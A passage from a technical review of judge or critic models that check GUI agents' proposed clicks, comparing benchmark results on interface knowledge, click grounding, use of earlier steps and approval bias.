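The most recent result on either test, from November 2026, continues the trend. Fan and colleagues tested Jev 1.14, a model from TypeSafe AI that takes text and images and returns a probability for each possible answer. They did not train it on interface actions. On GUI-Critic-Test, it judged 73.5 per cent of the new-instructions items and 81.8 per cent of the web items correctly. It got about 28 more new-instructions items right than GUI-Critic-R1, and about 80 more web items. Its lead over GUI-Critic-R1 on the web items is far outside the margin of error, and it also got 57 more of them right than GPT-4o.

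The test items had been public for some time, so Jev may have seen some of them in training. Fan and colleagues found that without the screenshot, its accuracy on new instructions fell below that of the rule that reads only the action type. Jev was therefore using the image, not just answers memorised from the text, though it may still have seen the screenshots before. Even with any help from this, Jev is wrong on about one in four new-instructions items and one in five or six web items.

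*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* reports a higher figure for a vision-language model that judged proposed actions before execution. The model agreed with human experts on 88.7 per cent of 200 steps, taken from trajectories synthesised to train agents. A judge can easily reach that level of agreement if most steps are valid, as they are in CUAStepBench, so the figure is no evidence that this judge was better than Jev.

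Nobody seems to have published scores on either test for the strongest general models of late 2026. General models have become much better at finding things on a screen, which should help them judge clicks, though they must also know what the clicked control does. On *PointerBench* (2026), a test of pointing at small or hard-to-distinguish targets, GPT-5 scores 23.0 out of 100, GPT-5.6 Sol 77.7 and Claude Fable 5 83.2.

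## Knowing what a control does and what will follow

A judge that finds a button on the screen may still not know what the button does. The 2025 claim rests on the premise that general models misjudge interface actions because they lack such knowledge. Knowledge of interfaces can mean several things, and a model may have one without the others:

- Element knowledge is knowing what a control is and what state it is in, for example that an unlabelled bin icon stands for "delete" or that a grey button is disabled.
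- Conventions are what an app or platform expects of its users, such as clicking on a field before typing into it, or looking for a setting in a particular menu.
- Consequences are what an action will change, both on the next screen and beyond it, as when a click sends an email.

*GUI Knowledge Bench* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tests all of these with 3,483 questions about 292 applications on phones, computers and the web. To try to keep other abilities from affecting the result, the benchmark marks the control in question with a red box or dot, so the model doesn't have to find it, and has the model pick its answer from a list instead of writing one.

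### Recognising controls and their state

General models can usually identify what a control does. On 422 questions about the function of a marked control, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each got about 84 per cent right. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the backbone of both critics from 2025, got 68 per cent. On questions about state, such as whether a switch is on, its score dropped to 53 per cent, while the three stronger models got 79 to 83 per cent.

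Shi and colleagues give an example from Apple's Safari browser, in which a panel headed "What's New in Safari" lies over a grid of icons. When asked whether the panel blocks the icons, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both answer that it does, but the panel is only a notification. Gemini's reasoning correctly states that a modal window disables whatever is behind it until the user closes it, but misses the fact that this Safari panel isn't modal. A judge that made the same mistake would reject a correct click on an icon and send the agent to close the panel first.

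### What apps and platforms expect

In almost every interface, a text field accepts typing only after the user has clicked on it. Wu and colleagues list typing too early among agents' recurring errors, and attribute it to agents missing the small visual change that marks an active field. A judge might approve premature typing for the same reason, or because it doesn't know the rule, and its verdict alone wouldn't show which reason applied.

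Other conventions vary between systems. A file may open with a single click on one system and need a double click on another. Shi and colleagues tested this by showing models two consecutive screenshots and asking which type of action led from one to the other. o3 answered 76 per cent of the 587 questions correctly, GPT-5 72 per cent and the backbone 51 per cent. On desktop computers, models often confused single, double and right clicks.

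Each app also has its own procedures. Shi and colleagues describe two failures of UI-TARS-1.5-7B, an open model trained to operate interfaces. One task was to turn comma-separated text into a table in LibreOffice Writer. The dialog had "Tabs" selected as the separator, but the model concluded that this "perfectly matches our need to separate by commas". The other task was to add a note, which requires opening the Notes pane with the View button. The model kept inserting comments and text boxes instead.

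The notes task is better evidence of missing knowledge than the table task, because it depends on knowing where the app keeps its Notes pane. In the table task, the model had registered both the word "Tabs" and the commas in the text. It could have detected the conflict without any knowledge of LibreOffice, and may just have accepted the default.

*ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests agents, not judges, on the conventions of individual controls. Its 2,910 web tasks cover 97 types of control, from date pickers to sliders, and take people a median of two steps each. In one task, the page shows three similar tables, and the agent must filter the one called "Invoices" by payment status and currency. The filters take effect only when the agent presses that table's own "Apply" button. A judge that didn't know this would let the agent finish with the right filters chosen but not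 applied.

Success varied greatly with the type of control. Averaged over six general models and four ways of operating the page, agents completed 92 per cent of tasks with command and navigation controls and 86 per cent with controls that offer a few fixed choices. They completed 62 per cent with advanced editors, 59 per cent with sliders and other controls that need a precise value, and 48 per cent with drag-and-drop and similar controls. Columns resized by dragging were among the worst, with 24 per cent of tasks completed, although a person needs only one or two steps to do them.

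Guan and colleagues sorted the failures by cause in two ways. Using fixed rules on 8,864 failures of five models, they attributed 10 per cent to not knowing a control's particular procedure and 12 per cent to leaving out a final step such as "Apply". Using a language model to read 2,752 failures of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, they attributed 24 and 20 per cent to the same two causes. In tables with editable cells, for instance, agents found the right row but didn't open the cell for editing or didn't save the change in the way the table required. Not knowing interface conventions was still a substantial cause of wrong actions in 2026, but in both counts more than half of the failures had other causes. With sliders, for example, agents usually found the right control but couldn't drag it to the right value.

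The same model's success rate can also depend heavily on how it receives the page. GPT-5 mini completed 83 per cent of the tasks when it had a screenshot and a text list of the page's controls, but 49 per cent when it had only the screenshot and had to give coordinates. Its knowledge of web controls was the same in both cases. The list names each control and removes the need for coordinates, so the extra failures without it probably come from misreading the page or missing the target. The stronger GPT-5.4 did slightly better without the list, completing 84 per cent of the tasks compared with 82 per cent with it.

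### Predicting what will happen

A pre-execution judge has to predict what an action will do. Shi and colleagues tested this ability by marking an action on a screenshot and asking models to pick the screen that followed. The wrong options included the unchanged screen and similar-looking screens from the same recordings. On 580 questions, o3 got 75 per cent right, GPT-5 72 per cent, the backbone 52 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 50 per cent.

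A judge often needs only a rougher prediction. In an example from Wanyan and colleagues, the user wants to delete duplicate entries in an expense app, and the agent proposes to click "Statistics". The critic predicts that this will open a statistics page, which will probably not help to find duplicates, and recommends "Expense Logs" instead. It can do this without predicting what the statistics page looks like. In other cases, predicting the next screen is not enough, because the effect that matters happens elsewhere.

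Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *WebGuard*, tested predictions of such effects. Trained annotators explored 193 websites and gave 4,939 actions one of three labels:

- Safe: the action has no lasting effect. Typing a review without submitting it is an example.
- Low risk: the effect is minor and reversible and concerns only the user, as when an item goes into a shopping cart.
- High risk: the effect is significant or irreversible, or may involve other people. Examples are sending an email and deleting an account.

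The judge receives the page with the action marked and predicts the action's risk label. Weighted by the number of actions in each part of the test, o3 was right about 60 per cent of the time with screenshots and GPT-4o 57.5 per cent. Low-risk actions make up 46 per cent of the whole dataset, so always answering "low" would do only moderately worse. GPT-4o also missed more than half of the high-risk actions in every part of the test. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored about 39 per cent before Zheng and colleagues trained it on 1,982 labelled actions, and 80.4 per cent afterwards.

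This seems to strongly support the view that general models lack knowledge of consequences and that training supplies it, but the scores on 143 test actions from 15 little-visited websites make this less clear. Zheng and colleagues included these sites because large models probably know little about them, and GPT-4o did do worse on them, scoring 48 per cent. The trained model scored 85 per cent, although its training data contained none of the 15 sites, so it can't have learned facts about them. It may have learned general signs that a button is consequential, which would count as knowledge of interfaces. It may also have learned where these annotators drew the line between safe, low and high risk. The instructions gave every model the definitions and some examples, but definitions leave many borderline cases open.

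The remaining errors show a lack of site-specific knowledge. In one, the judge rates a click on a "Checkout" button as high risk because the word suggests a purchase. Whether the click places an order depends on the shop, so a judge can know what "checkout" means and still get this wrong. Judges also tended to rate the intermediate steps of a passport application as high risk, although nothing irrevocable happens until the agent presses "Submit".

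### Whether models that know more judge better

If missing knowledge causes misjudgement, models with more knowledge of interfaces should judge actions better. Six models have scores on both Shi and colleagues' tests and OS-Critic Bench, Wu and colleagues' test of single actions. The table gives the share of correct answers, with the number of questions in the heading. The GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL-8B versions may differ slightly between the two tests.

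| Model | Function of a control (422) | State (218) | Next screen (580) | Judging actions (738) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.1% | 78.9% | 71.6% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.4% | 81.2% | 71.0% | 67.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 74.8% | 49.8% | 66.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 76.3% | 68.8% | 67.1% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 67.8% | 53.2% | 51.7% | 58.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 59.5% | 49.5% | 22.2% | 57.5% |

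The models rank in almost the same order on element knowledge as on judging actions. This fits the premise that element knowledge helps judging, but stronger models tend to be better at everything, including reading small text and following instructions, so the rankings would probably match even if it didn't help. Predicting the next screen correlates less closely with judging, although it should matter most to a model that judges actions before they are executed. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, was much worse than Qwen3-VL-8B at picking the next screen but clearly better at judging actions.

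Comparing the two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL is more informative. The 72-billion-parameter version picked the right next screen 358 times out of 580, while the 7-billion-parameter version did so 300 times. The larger version also got 35 more of the 218 questions on state right, and 41 more of the 422 on function. On GUI-Critic-Test, however, it led by only 17 actions, well within the margin of error.

Shi and colleagues removed questions about controls and their state that the smaller model could answer without the screenshot, which lowers that model's score on this type of question. They describe no such filter for the next-screen questions, where the gap of 58 is too large to be chance. So the larger model knows more about interfaces but is hardly better at judging actions. This is fairly strong evidence that missing knowledge isn't the main cause of misjudgement, at least for these two models.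 It isn't conclusive, because the two tests cover different apps, and the larger model's extra knowledge may not be the knowledge needed to judge the actions in GUI-Critic-Test.

### GPT-4o before and after the click

Wanyan and colleagues based their explanation on a comparison of judging actions before execution with judging them afterwards. They used AndroidWorld, a set of 116 tasks in 20 apps on an emulated Android phone. In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-VL-72B was the agent and GPT-4o the judge. In a supplementary experiment, GPT-4o was both. The table shows the share of tasks the agent completed.

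| Agent | No judge | GPT-4o judges before execution | GPT-4o judges after execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22.4% | 22.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o | 23.9% | 24.0% | 26.4% |

In both experiments, judging actions after they were taken helped, while judging them beforehand made practically no difference. Wanyan and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o's inability to predict what an action will do.

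The difference is about three tasks in each experiment. With 116 tasks and success rates near 24 per cent, two independent runs would have to differ by about 13 tasks before chance became an unlikely explanation. The threshold is somewhat lower here because the runs used the same tasks. The gap is a little more credible because it appears with two agents, but both experiments used the same judge model and tasks, so the second adds less evidence than an independent one would.

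Even if the gap is real, it has at least three possible explanations. One is that GPT-4o can't predict consequences. Another is that it misjudges where the click will land, which the new screen would show even to a judge that didn't know the app. The third is that wrong objections do less damage after execution, because the correct action has already happened and the agent can only undo or repeat it. GPT-4o could therefore help more after execution even if its verdicts were no more accurate. The comparison can't separate these explanations because it counts completed tasks rather than correct verdicts.

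Judging actions before execution saved steps more often than judging them afterwards. Among tasks that ended the same way with and without a judge, Wanyan and colleagues counted how often the agent needed fewer steps with one. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the agent, this happened in 26 per cent of cases when GPT-4o judged before execution and in 18 per cent when it judged afterwards. With GPT-4o as the agent, the figures were 43 and 32 per cent. GPT-4o's advance judgements evidently prevented some needless steps, which suggests that it could sometimes predict what the actions would do.

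### Judges that compare two screens

Newer work has built judges specifically to compare the screens before and after an action. The critic in *VisCritic* (2026) passes both screenshots through the same image encoder, which divides each into patches and describes every patch *i* by a vector *F*ᵢ. Subtracting the earlier vector from the later one gives the change Δ*F*ᵢ. The critic then computes a weighted sum of the changes, in which the patches that changed most count most:

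*v* = Σ αᵢ Δ*F*ᵢ, where αᵢ = exp(‖Δ*F*ᵢ‖/β) / Σⱼ exp(‖Δ*F*ⱼ‖/β)

Here ‖Δ*F*ᵢ‖ is the size of the change in patch *i*, and β is a learned number that sets how strongly the weight concentrates on the largest changes. The critic combines the changes with the text of the action and the goal. It returns the probability that the action succeeded, a progress score and an error type, such as "wrong target" or "no-op" (the action changed nothing).

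*VisCritic* tests what comparing screens contributes by setting this critic against two others with the same final judging layers. One works from written descriptions of the expected change, and the other from raw pixel differences. The full critic reaches an F1 of 84.6 per cent, compared with 66.2 for the text version and 70.5 for the pixel version. The text version does worst on changes that are hard to put into words, such as a highlighted button, with 58 per cent against 84. The pixel version does poorly when a whole page changes, because nearly every pixel differs whether or not the right page has opened.

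These figures suggest that a judge benefits greatly from seeing what happened after an action. They may overstate the benefit, because the critic learned partly from artificial errors. Some training examples pair an action with a screenshot from a different attempt. Such mismatches are easy to spot by comparing screens, but they rarely occur in use. If the test contained similar examples, it would favour the critic that compares screens.

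Evidence from live tasks is weaker. With the ShowUI agent on 34 AndroidWorld tasks, removing the check after execution lowered success from 24.8 to 21.4 per cent, a difference of about one task. On WebArena's 812 web tasks, the agent based on Qwen2.5-VL completed 29.4 per cent with this critic and 26.5 per cent with GUI-Critic-R1, which judges actions before they are executed. The difference is about 24 tasks, which *VisCritic* reports is statistically significant. But the newer critic is larger and was trained on web pages, whereas GUI-Critic-R1 was trained only on phone screens. On 369 desktop tasks, which neither critic was trained for, GUI-Critic-R1 was ahead by about one task.

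Models also make mistakes when they can see the result. Shi and colleagues gave models the last screenshots of an attempt and asked whether the task was complete. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered 70 per cent of 635 questions correctly. In one example, the task was to remove the Freeform app from the Dock, the row of icons on a Mac's screen. The agent had removed a different app, but o3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all said that Freeform was gone. The models only had to check which icon was missing, which required no prediction or knowledge of interface conventions.

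*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* measured how often agents notice a mistake after it has happened. Its 1,216 test cases are based on errors that real agents had made, and the agent being tested takes over immediately after the error or up to five steps later. GPT-5.1 recognised the error in 34 per cent of cases and Qwen3-VL-Plus in 65 per cent. Another model decided from the agents' output whether they had noticed the error. Nobody asked the agents directly, so a judge that is asked might do better. Some errors become visible only after several more steps. For example, if an agent edits the wrong copy of a file, the next screen may look correct.

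In the same work, the judge that checks whether a step was executed correctly matched human experts' verdicts 90.6 per cent of the time, barely more than the 88.7 per cent for the judge of proposed steps. The two tasks differ, but the gap would probably be larger if predicting a step's effect were the main obstacle.

### Models trained to operate interfaces

The strongest objection to the missing-knowledge explanation comes from models that have already had extensive training on interfaces. Their developers trained them to choose clicks and keystrokes, so they should know how apps work. On OS-Critic Bench, Wu and colleagues found that such models judged actions no better than general ones:

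| Model | Training | Correct verdicts out of 738 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | General | 430 (58.3%) |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | To operate interfaces | 424 (57.5%) |
| ScaleCUA-32B | To operate interfaces | 376 (51.0%) |
| ScaleCUA-7B | To operate interfaces | 339 (45.9%) |

Random verdicts would score about 369. Comparing the first two rows is most informative, because UI-TARS-1.5-7B was built from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The added training in operating interfaces left its ability to judge actions practically unchanged. Wu and colleagues conclude that skill at operating interfaces does not make a model good at evaluating actions.

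ScaleCUA-7B's score probably has another cause, which is that many of its replies contained no usable verdict and counted as errors. On the web part of the test, its accuracy and F1 imply that it correctly approved 47 of at least 78 valid actions and correctly rejected only 4 of at least 51 invalid ones. It therefore failed to approve at least 31 valid actions while rejecting hardly any invalid ones, which would be odd for a judge that answered every question. Training a model to output actions can make it worse at answering questions.

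The objection also depends on these models having more knowledge of interfaces than general ones, which is only partly true. UI-TARS-1.5-7B was better than its backbone at naming the type of action that leads from one screen to the next (59 per cent against 51) and at putting the steps of a task in order (55 per cent against 49). But it was worse at recognising what controls do, and it picked the right next screen only 22 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for the backbone. GUI-Owl-7B, another model trained to operate interfaces, also picked the right screen 22 per cent of the time. An agent can learn which action usually comes next without learning what would happen if it did something else, but a judge has to predict what a wrong action would do.

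The fall from 52 to 22 per cent weakens the objection, because it suggests that training a model to act doesn't teach it what actions will do. The fall is also a problem for the missing-knowledge explanation. Shi and colleagues think the training made the model less able to follow the format of their questions, in which case the 22 per cent is weak evidence of what it knows. If the model had lost much of its ability to predict the next screen, it should have become clearly worse at judging actions, but it judged only six fewer correctly than its backbone. So either the score doesn't measure knowledge, or this kind of knowledge contributes little to a small model's verdicts.

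These models may not be good at operating interfaces, either. On Guan and colleagues' web controls, the small specialised model UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed 12.6 per cent of the tasks from screenshots, compared with 83.8 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 85.4 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. By 2026, then, the best general models operated such controls far better than it did. A fair test of the objection would use a model that operates interfaces very well but has not been trained to judge, and general models now come closest to that.

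### Supplying the missing facts

The most direct way to find out whether a model lacks knowledge is to supply the knowledge and see what changes. Shi and colleagues did this with the agent UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which had failed both the table task and the notes task in all of its 32 attempts. It completed both once it had the required procedure. They then added a written plan to each task in OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks. The agent completed 24.8 per cent of the tasks without a plan, 27.6 per cent with plans by GPT-4o, 28.2 per cent with plans by people and 30.8 per cent with plans by o3.

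A plan gives the agent facts and also does its planning. o3's plans worked better than people's, which suggests that the wording or level of detail mattered too. GPT-4o's plans seem to have helped another model operate desktop software, although the gain of 2.8 points could be due to chance. If the gain is real, GPT-4o could draw on useful knowledge of how apps work, at least when asked to write it down. It could still fail to apply that knowledge to a particular click.

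Shi and colleagues also turned 39 of their questions into practical tasks. One question shows a search page where the switch that limits results to Japan is off, and asks whether the results are limited to Japan. The matching task is to turn the switch on. No model completed a task if it had answered the corresponding question incorrectly, and Shi and colleagues conclude that a lack of knowledge guarantees failure. But the models also failed at least 80 per cent of the tasks whose questions they had answered correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed every task, whether or not it had answered the question correctly, so its results can't show that missing knowledge was the reason. The study does show that a model can understand a control and still fail to use it, which Shi and colleagues attribute mainly to imprecise clicks.

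Both experiments concern agents, and neither group behind the 2025 claim tested the premise about judges. Researchers could test it by taking actions that a general model misjudges and requesting a new verdict with the relevant lines of the app's manual added to the instructions. For the "Checkout" button, the added line might state that the shop shows an order summary before it charges the customer. Other runs would add irrelevant lines of equal length, because any extra text may change how carefully a model checks an action or how readily it rejects one. If only the relevant lines corrected the verdict, missing knowledge probably caused the error.

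## Seeing where a click lands and remembering what was done

A judge model can misidentify which control a click will hit, or fail to account for what the agent has already done, even if it can describe what every control in the app does. Marking the click's location on the screenshot or providing a better record of earlier steps may correct such errors without giving the model any more information about how apps work.

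### Finding the control under a click

A judge that receives the action "click (540, 2211)" has to locate that point on the image and recognise what is there. On a phone screen 1,080 pixels wide and 2,400 high, the point is halfway across and near the bottom. The coordinates may also be on a different scale from the one the judge expects. For example, Qwen2.5-VL gives positions in pixels of the image it receives, so *Vanguard* (Mao, Fan and colleagues, 2026) had to convert them to a grid from 0 to 1,000 before passing them to a judge.

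Agents often describe a click in words along with giving its coordinates. A judge can use the description more easily than the coordinates, but the description only states what the agent meant to click. In an example from *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents*, the agent announces a click on the "Sales" menu, the right choice, but its coordinates fall on the neighbouring "Catalog" icon. GUI-Critic-R1, Wanyan and colleagues' critic, approved the click and predicted that it would succeed. It normally receives a screenshot with a red circle at the click position. If it received one here, marking the position isn't enough to stop a judge from relying on the description.

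The same work presents a system called HiViG, whose critic has to look at the screen before it considers the description. The critic is a fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B. A red X on the screenshot shows where the click will land, and the instructions set out the order of the check:

1. Read the text or icon directly under the centre of the X.
2. Name the elements next to it.
3. State which control the click will hit.
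4. Compare that control with the agent's description.

The critic then predicts what the click will do and decides whether it serves the user's goal. Its training data contained 16,000 correct actions and 16,000 that a model had altered to include a plausible error. The agent's description was missing from 30 per cent of these examples so that the critic could not learn to depend on it.

To test the marker and the missing descriptions, the HiViG team trained other versions of the critic and had each advise the same agent, Qwen3-VL-32B. The table shows the share of tasks the agent completed with each version.

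| Critic's training | Web (154 tasks) | Phone (138 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Marker, description hidden in 30% of examples | 25.3% | 51.5% |
| No marker, description hidden in 30% | 20.8% | 46.4% |
| Marker, description never hidden | 25.3% | 47.1% |
| Marker, description hidden in 50% | 26.0% | 49.3% |

The agent completed about seven fewer tasks on each test when the critic was trained without the marker. When the description was never hidden, the agent completed about six fewer tasks on phones and no fewer on the web, so those six tasks are the only evidence for hiding it. The losses are probably real for these tasks, because a critic trained for twice as long came within about one task of the original on both tests, but the effects might be larger or smaller on other tasks. With no help, the agent completed 44.2 per cent of the phone tasks, so most of HiViG's benefit on phones disappeared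 when either precaution was missing. These figures measure completed tasks, not how many misplaced clicks each critic caught.

On phones, hiding the description in half of the training examples worked less well than hiding it in 30 per cent. The HiViG team suggests that hiding it too often makes training differ from actual use, where the critic always receives the description.

These results are relevant to the 2025 claim because Wu and colleagues gave their judges coordinates as text. Some of the general models' errors on OS-Critic Bench may therefore come from misjudging where the click lands. The newest general models should make fewer such errors, since they are much better at pointing to small targets. The HiViG experiment tested only an 8-billion-parameter critic, so it doesn't show how much a marker would help these newer models.

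A model can find the right spot on the screen and still misread what is there. An agent asked to draw a red circle in Windows Paint chose dark red from the palette, and HiViG's critic did not flag the mistake.

### Judging without the screen or the earlier steps

Mao and colleagues measured what each input contributes by changing one at a time. In their system, the small model Qwen3-VL-2B proposes four actions for each step. The judge is Jev, the general model with the best result so far on GUI-Critic-Test, and it gives each action a probability of being right. The system keeps the action most likely to be right if its probability clears a threshold, and otherwise has the larger Qwen3-VL-8B choose.

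The main test uses 1,795 recorded steps from Mind2Web, a collection of web tasks. A step counts as right if the chosen action matches the recording. Mao and colleagues adjusted the threshold so that the larger model chose 22 to 24 per cent of the steps in every version. The AUROC column shows how well Jev's scores separated right from wrong among its top choices, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

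| What the judge receives | Steps right | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot, earlier steps and action | 66.6% | 0.807 |
| The same without the screenshot | 63.1% | 0.764 |
| The same with a screenshot from another task | 60.8% | 0.673 |
| The same without the earlier steps | 64.6% | 0.766 |
| The same plus the agent's reasoning | 62.5% | 0.756 |

Every change made the result significantly worse, but Jev still did fairly well without the screenshot. If Jev had picked actions at random, the system would have got about 49 per cent of the steps right. Without seeing the page, Jev added about 14 points to that, probably because the judge in this test also receives a written list of eight controls on the page. It can read the name of the control the agent wants to click without having to find it.

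The list fails when two controls have similar descriptions. On one travel page, the correct action was to type a city into the departure field. With the screenshot, Jev assigned a probability of 0.94 to this action and 0.03 to typing the city into the destination field. Without the screenshot, it accepted a click on the destination field with a probability of 0.75.

Phones are a harder case because the judge has no list of controls. It receives the coordinates of the tap and a screenshot with a red circle at that point. On 525 steps from AndroidControl, removing the screenshot lowered success from 51.0 to 45.1 per cent and the AUROC from 0.714 to 0.529. Without the screenshot, Jev couldn't see what lay at the coordinates, and its scores barely distinguished correct top choices from wrong ones.

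Removing the earlier steps lowered success on the web by only 2.0 points. Success fell by the same amount when Mao and colleagues reworded the question to "Is this action a mistake?" and reversed the answer. But the test probably understates the value of history, because the recorded steps before each action are all correct. The judge is therefore never tested on an agent that has clicked in the wrong place and is about to do it again.

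### Why a fluent justification can mislead

Adding the agent's reasoning to the judge's input hurt the judge's performance more than removing the screenshot did. The reasoning was a few sentences that the small model wrote before each proposed action, explaining what the agent was trying to do. Mao and colleagues' explanation is that a fluent justification makes wrong actions more convincing.

In the "Sales" example, an agent that has misjudged the menu's position might write that "Sales" leads to the order reports the user wants. This can be true without revealing that the click will land on "Catalog". The justification comes from the same reading of the screen as the error, so it repeats the error as fact and isn't an independent check.

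The loss came with a fall in AUROC from 0.807 to 0.756, so Jev had become worse at telling right actions from wrong ones. Reading a justification for each action could make a judge more lenient towards all of them, but that alone would not explain the loss. Mao and colleagues chose a new threshold for each version, which would largely cancel a uniform rise in the scores, and such a rise would not change the AUROC.

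The result comes from one judge reading the reasoning of a very small model. A stronger agent's reasoning might include accurate observations that the judge missed. Unlike an argument for the action, a statement of intent can also be checked against the screen. If the agent's stated target is "Sales" and the X is on "Catalog", the contradiction reveals the mistake. HiViG's critic first identifies the control independently, then checks for such contradictions.

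### Errors that depend on what came before

Wu and colleagues built their training data around four kinds of error that they had observed in agents:

- Operation failure: the agent misses a small change on the screen. It types before clicking on the text field, repeats a click that has already worked, or keeps scrolling at the end of a page.
- Inefficient error state recovery: the agent reaches an unexpected screen and carries on instead of going back.
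- Mistimed task termination: the agent stops before the task is complete, or continues afterwards.
- Inaccurate element localisation: the agent chooses the right type of action but applies it to the wrong control, or clicks just outside the right one.

The researchers created examples of four kinds of error by altering recorded attempts. For operation failures, they put typing before the click that should come first, repeated a click or added useless scrolling. For termination errors, they cut an attempt short and added "finish", or added more actions to a completed attempt. For localisation errors, they moved the action to another control on the same screen. For recovery errors, they replaced the expected screen with one from another attempt and labelled every action except "back" as wrong. This rule is crude, since closing a pop-up or using a menu can also be a sensible way to recover.

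A judge can catch a localisation error from the current screen and the click position. Catching most of the other errors requires some knowledge of the earlier steps. Wu and colleagues attribute localisation errors to weak perception and the rest mainly to weak planning and reasoning. They don't list ignorance of particular apps as a main cause of any of the four error types, although they blamed GPT-4o's poor advice on missing knowledge. Much of what their critic learned to detect therefore requires little knowledge of individual apps.

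In the video example from Wanyan and colleagues, the agent records the one video the user asked for and then proposes pressing the record button again, which is a case of mistimed task termination. A judge that sees only the request, the screen and the proposed action should approve, because pressing the button is how one takes a video. If it also sees the list of earlier steps, it should object and recommend "finish". More knowledge of camera apps would not help, because the screen, the action and the button's function are the same whether or not the video has already been recorded.

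The history must also record what happened, since a list of attempted actions can mislead. In another example from HiViG, the agent tried to open a route planner but clicked in the wrong place, and the planner didn't open. GUI-Critic-R1 judged the click correct, and the agent repeated it. A list of actions would show the click as though it had opened the planner. HiViG instead compares the screens before and after each action and records whether anything changed.

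### Why more screenshots can make a judge worse

Wan and colleagues found that giving a judge all the earlier screenshots, the simplest way to show it what happened, can make its judgments worse. They selected 123 attempts from CUAStepBench in which a single screenshot is enough to tell whether the task succeeded. The judge was Qwen3-VL-8B, using an existing method called CUAJudge that reads all the images at once. They always included the decisive screenshot, then added either other screenshots from the same attempt or images of pure noise that took up the same amount of input.

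Adding real screenshots lowered the judge's F1 from 68 to 61 per cent. With noise images, F1 stayed level up to eight images and then rose, so input length can't explain the fall, and the cause must be what the extra screenshots show. With the real screenshots, precision fell from 56 to 45 per cent while recall rose slightly, so the judge marked more failed attempts as successful. Perhaps it treated signs of progress on earlier screens as evidence of success and missed the one detail that showed the attempt had failed.

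The experiment tested only one small model on judging whole attempts, so a stronger model, or a judge of single actions, may be less affected. It does show that surrounding material can make a judge perform worse even when the judge has been given the necessary evidence.

Wan and colleagues' own system, SeekJudge, turns the attempt into a written timeline. For each step, the timeline states what changed on the screen and which control the action hit. The judge reads the timeline and can then ask questions about one screenshot at a time. They tested the parts of this system with two strong general models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, measuring F1 for finding wrong steps:

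| What the judge can use | F1 for wrong steps |
|---|---|
| Changes, names of controls and questions about screenshots | 45.7% |
| Changes and names of controls | 38.7% |
| Changes only | 40.1% |
| Names of controls only | 34.3% |

Leaving out the changes did more harm than leaving out the names of the controls. The judgements were made after execution, when the change on the screen often shows what the click hit. A judge that has to decide before execution can't see that change, so it depends more on finding the control.

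A written history can also preserve a mistake. In one of HiViG's failures, an agent tried to delete an alarm on a phone but only hid its details. The critic recorded the alarm as deleted, so the summary for the following steps was wrong.

### What training fixed and what a better input fixed

HiViG gives its written history to the agent and a list of earlier actions to the critic. In an experiment on the 154 web tasks, two different agents were tested with the history alone, the critic's verdicts alone, and both together.

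| Help for the agent | Qwen3-VL-32B | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 30.5% |
| Verdict on each action | 21.4% | 35.1% |
| Summary of progress | 23.4% | 42.9% |
| Both | 25.3% | 45.5% |

With Gemini 3 Flash, the summary alone added 19 completed tasks and the verdicts alone added 7. With Qwen3-VL-32B, the gains were 16 and 13. Agents evidently lose track of their progress, and reminding them helped more than checking their actions. This is only indirect evidence about judges, because the experiment never tested the critic without the list of earlier actions.

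Training did little to improve the summaries. When an untrained Qwen3-VL-8B wrote them and a trained critic judged the actions, the Qwen agent completed 24.7 per cent of the tasks, one task fewer than when HiViG's trained model did both jobs. A model trained only to write summaries did slightly worse, at 23.4 per cent. The benefit came from giving the agent a record of its progress, and a general model could write that record about as well as a trained one.

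Training seems to matter more for judging clicks. The same agent completed 12.3 per cent of the web tasks with an untrained Qwen3-VL-8B as its critic and 21.4 per cent with HiViG's critic and no summary. The two critics also had different instructions, so training may not account for the whole gap. But the content of the training data clearly made a difference. HiViG's training examples explain each correct action using the screen that followed it. When the model writing these explanations predicted the outcome without that screen, the agent's success rate fell from 25.3 to 20.8 per cent, the same drop as when the marker was removed.

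The marker changes the input, but HiViG's critic was also trained to use it, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Training and changing the input each helped with reliance on the agent's words. HiViG reduced this reliance on phones by hiding the description during part of the training, while Mao and colleagues avoided the harm without training by leaving the reasoning out of the input.

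It is less clear how much Wu and colleagues' training helped their critic judge repeated clicks, poor recovery and mistimed stopping. The critic judged 72 more actions correctly than its backbone on OS-Critic Bench, but they report their main results by platform (phone, desktop and web), not by the four types of error, so the gain could come mostly from one type.

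## The tendency to approve, and unreliable confidence

Approval bias is a judge model's tendency to approve wrong actions even when it has the information to reject them, such as what a button does, where the click will land and what the earlier steps were. It is hard to distinguish from ignorance, because a model without knowledge of a rule can't detect when an action breaks it. Evidence of bias has to show that the model approves too many actions and that it had the knowledge to reject the wrong ones.

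### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

Suppose two judges each review 100 proposed actions, half of them valid:

| Judge | Valid actions approved (of 50) | Invalid actions approved (of 50) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 25 | 70% |
| B | 35 | 15 | 70% |

Judge A approves 70 actions although only 50 are valid, an excess of 20 percentage points. Judge B makes as many mistakes as Judge A, but it wrongly approves as many actions as it wrongly rejects. It therefore approves exactly 50 and has no approval bias.

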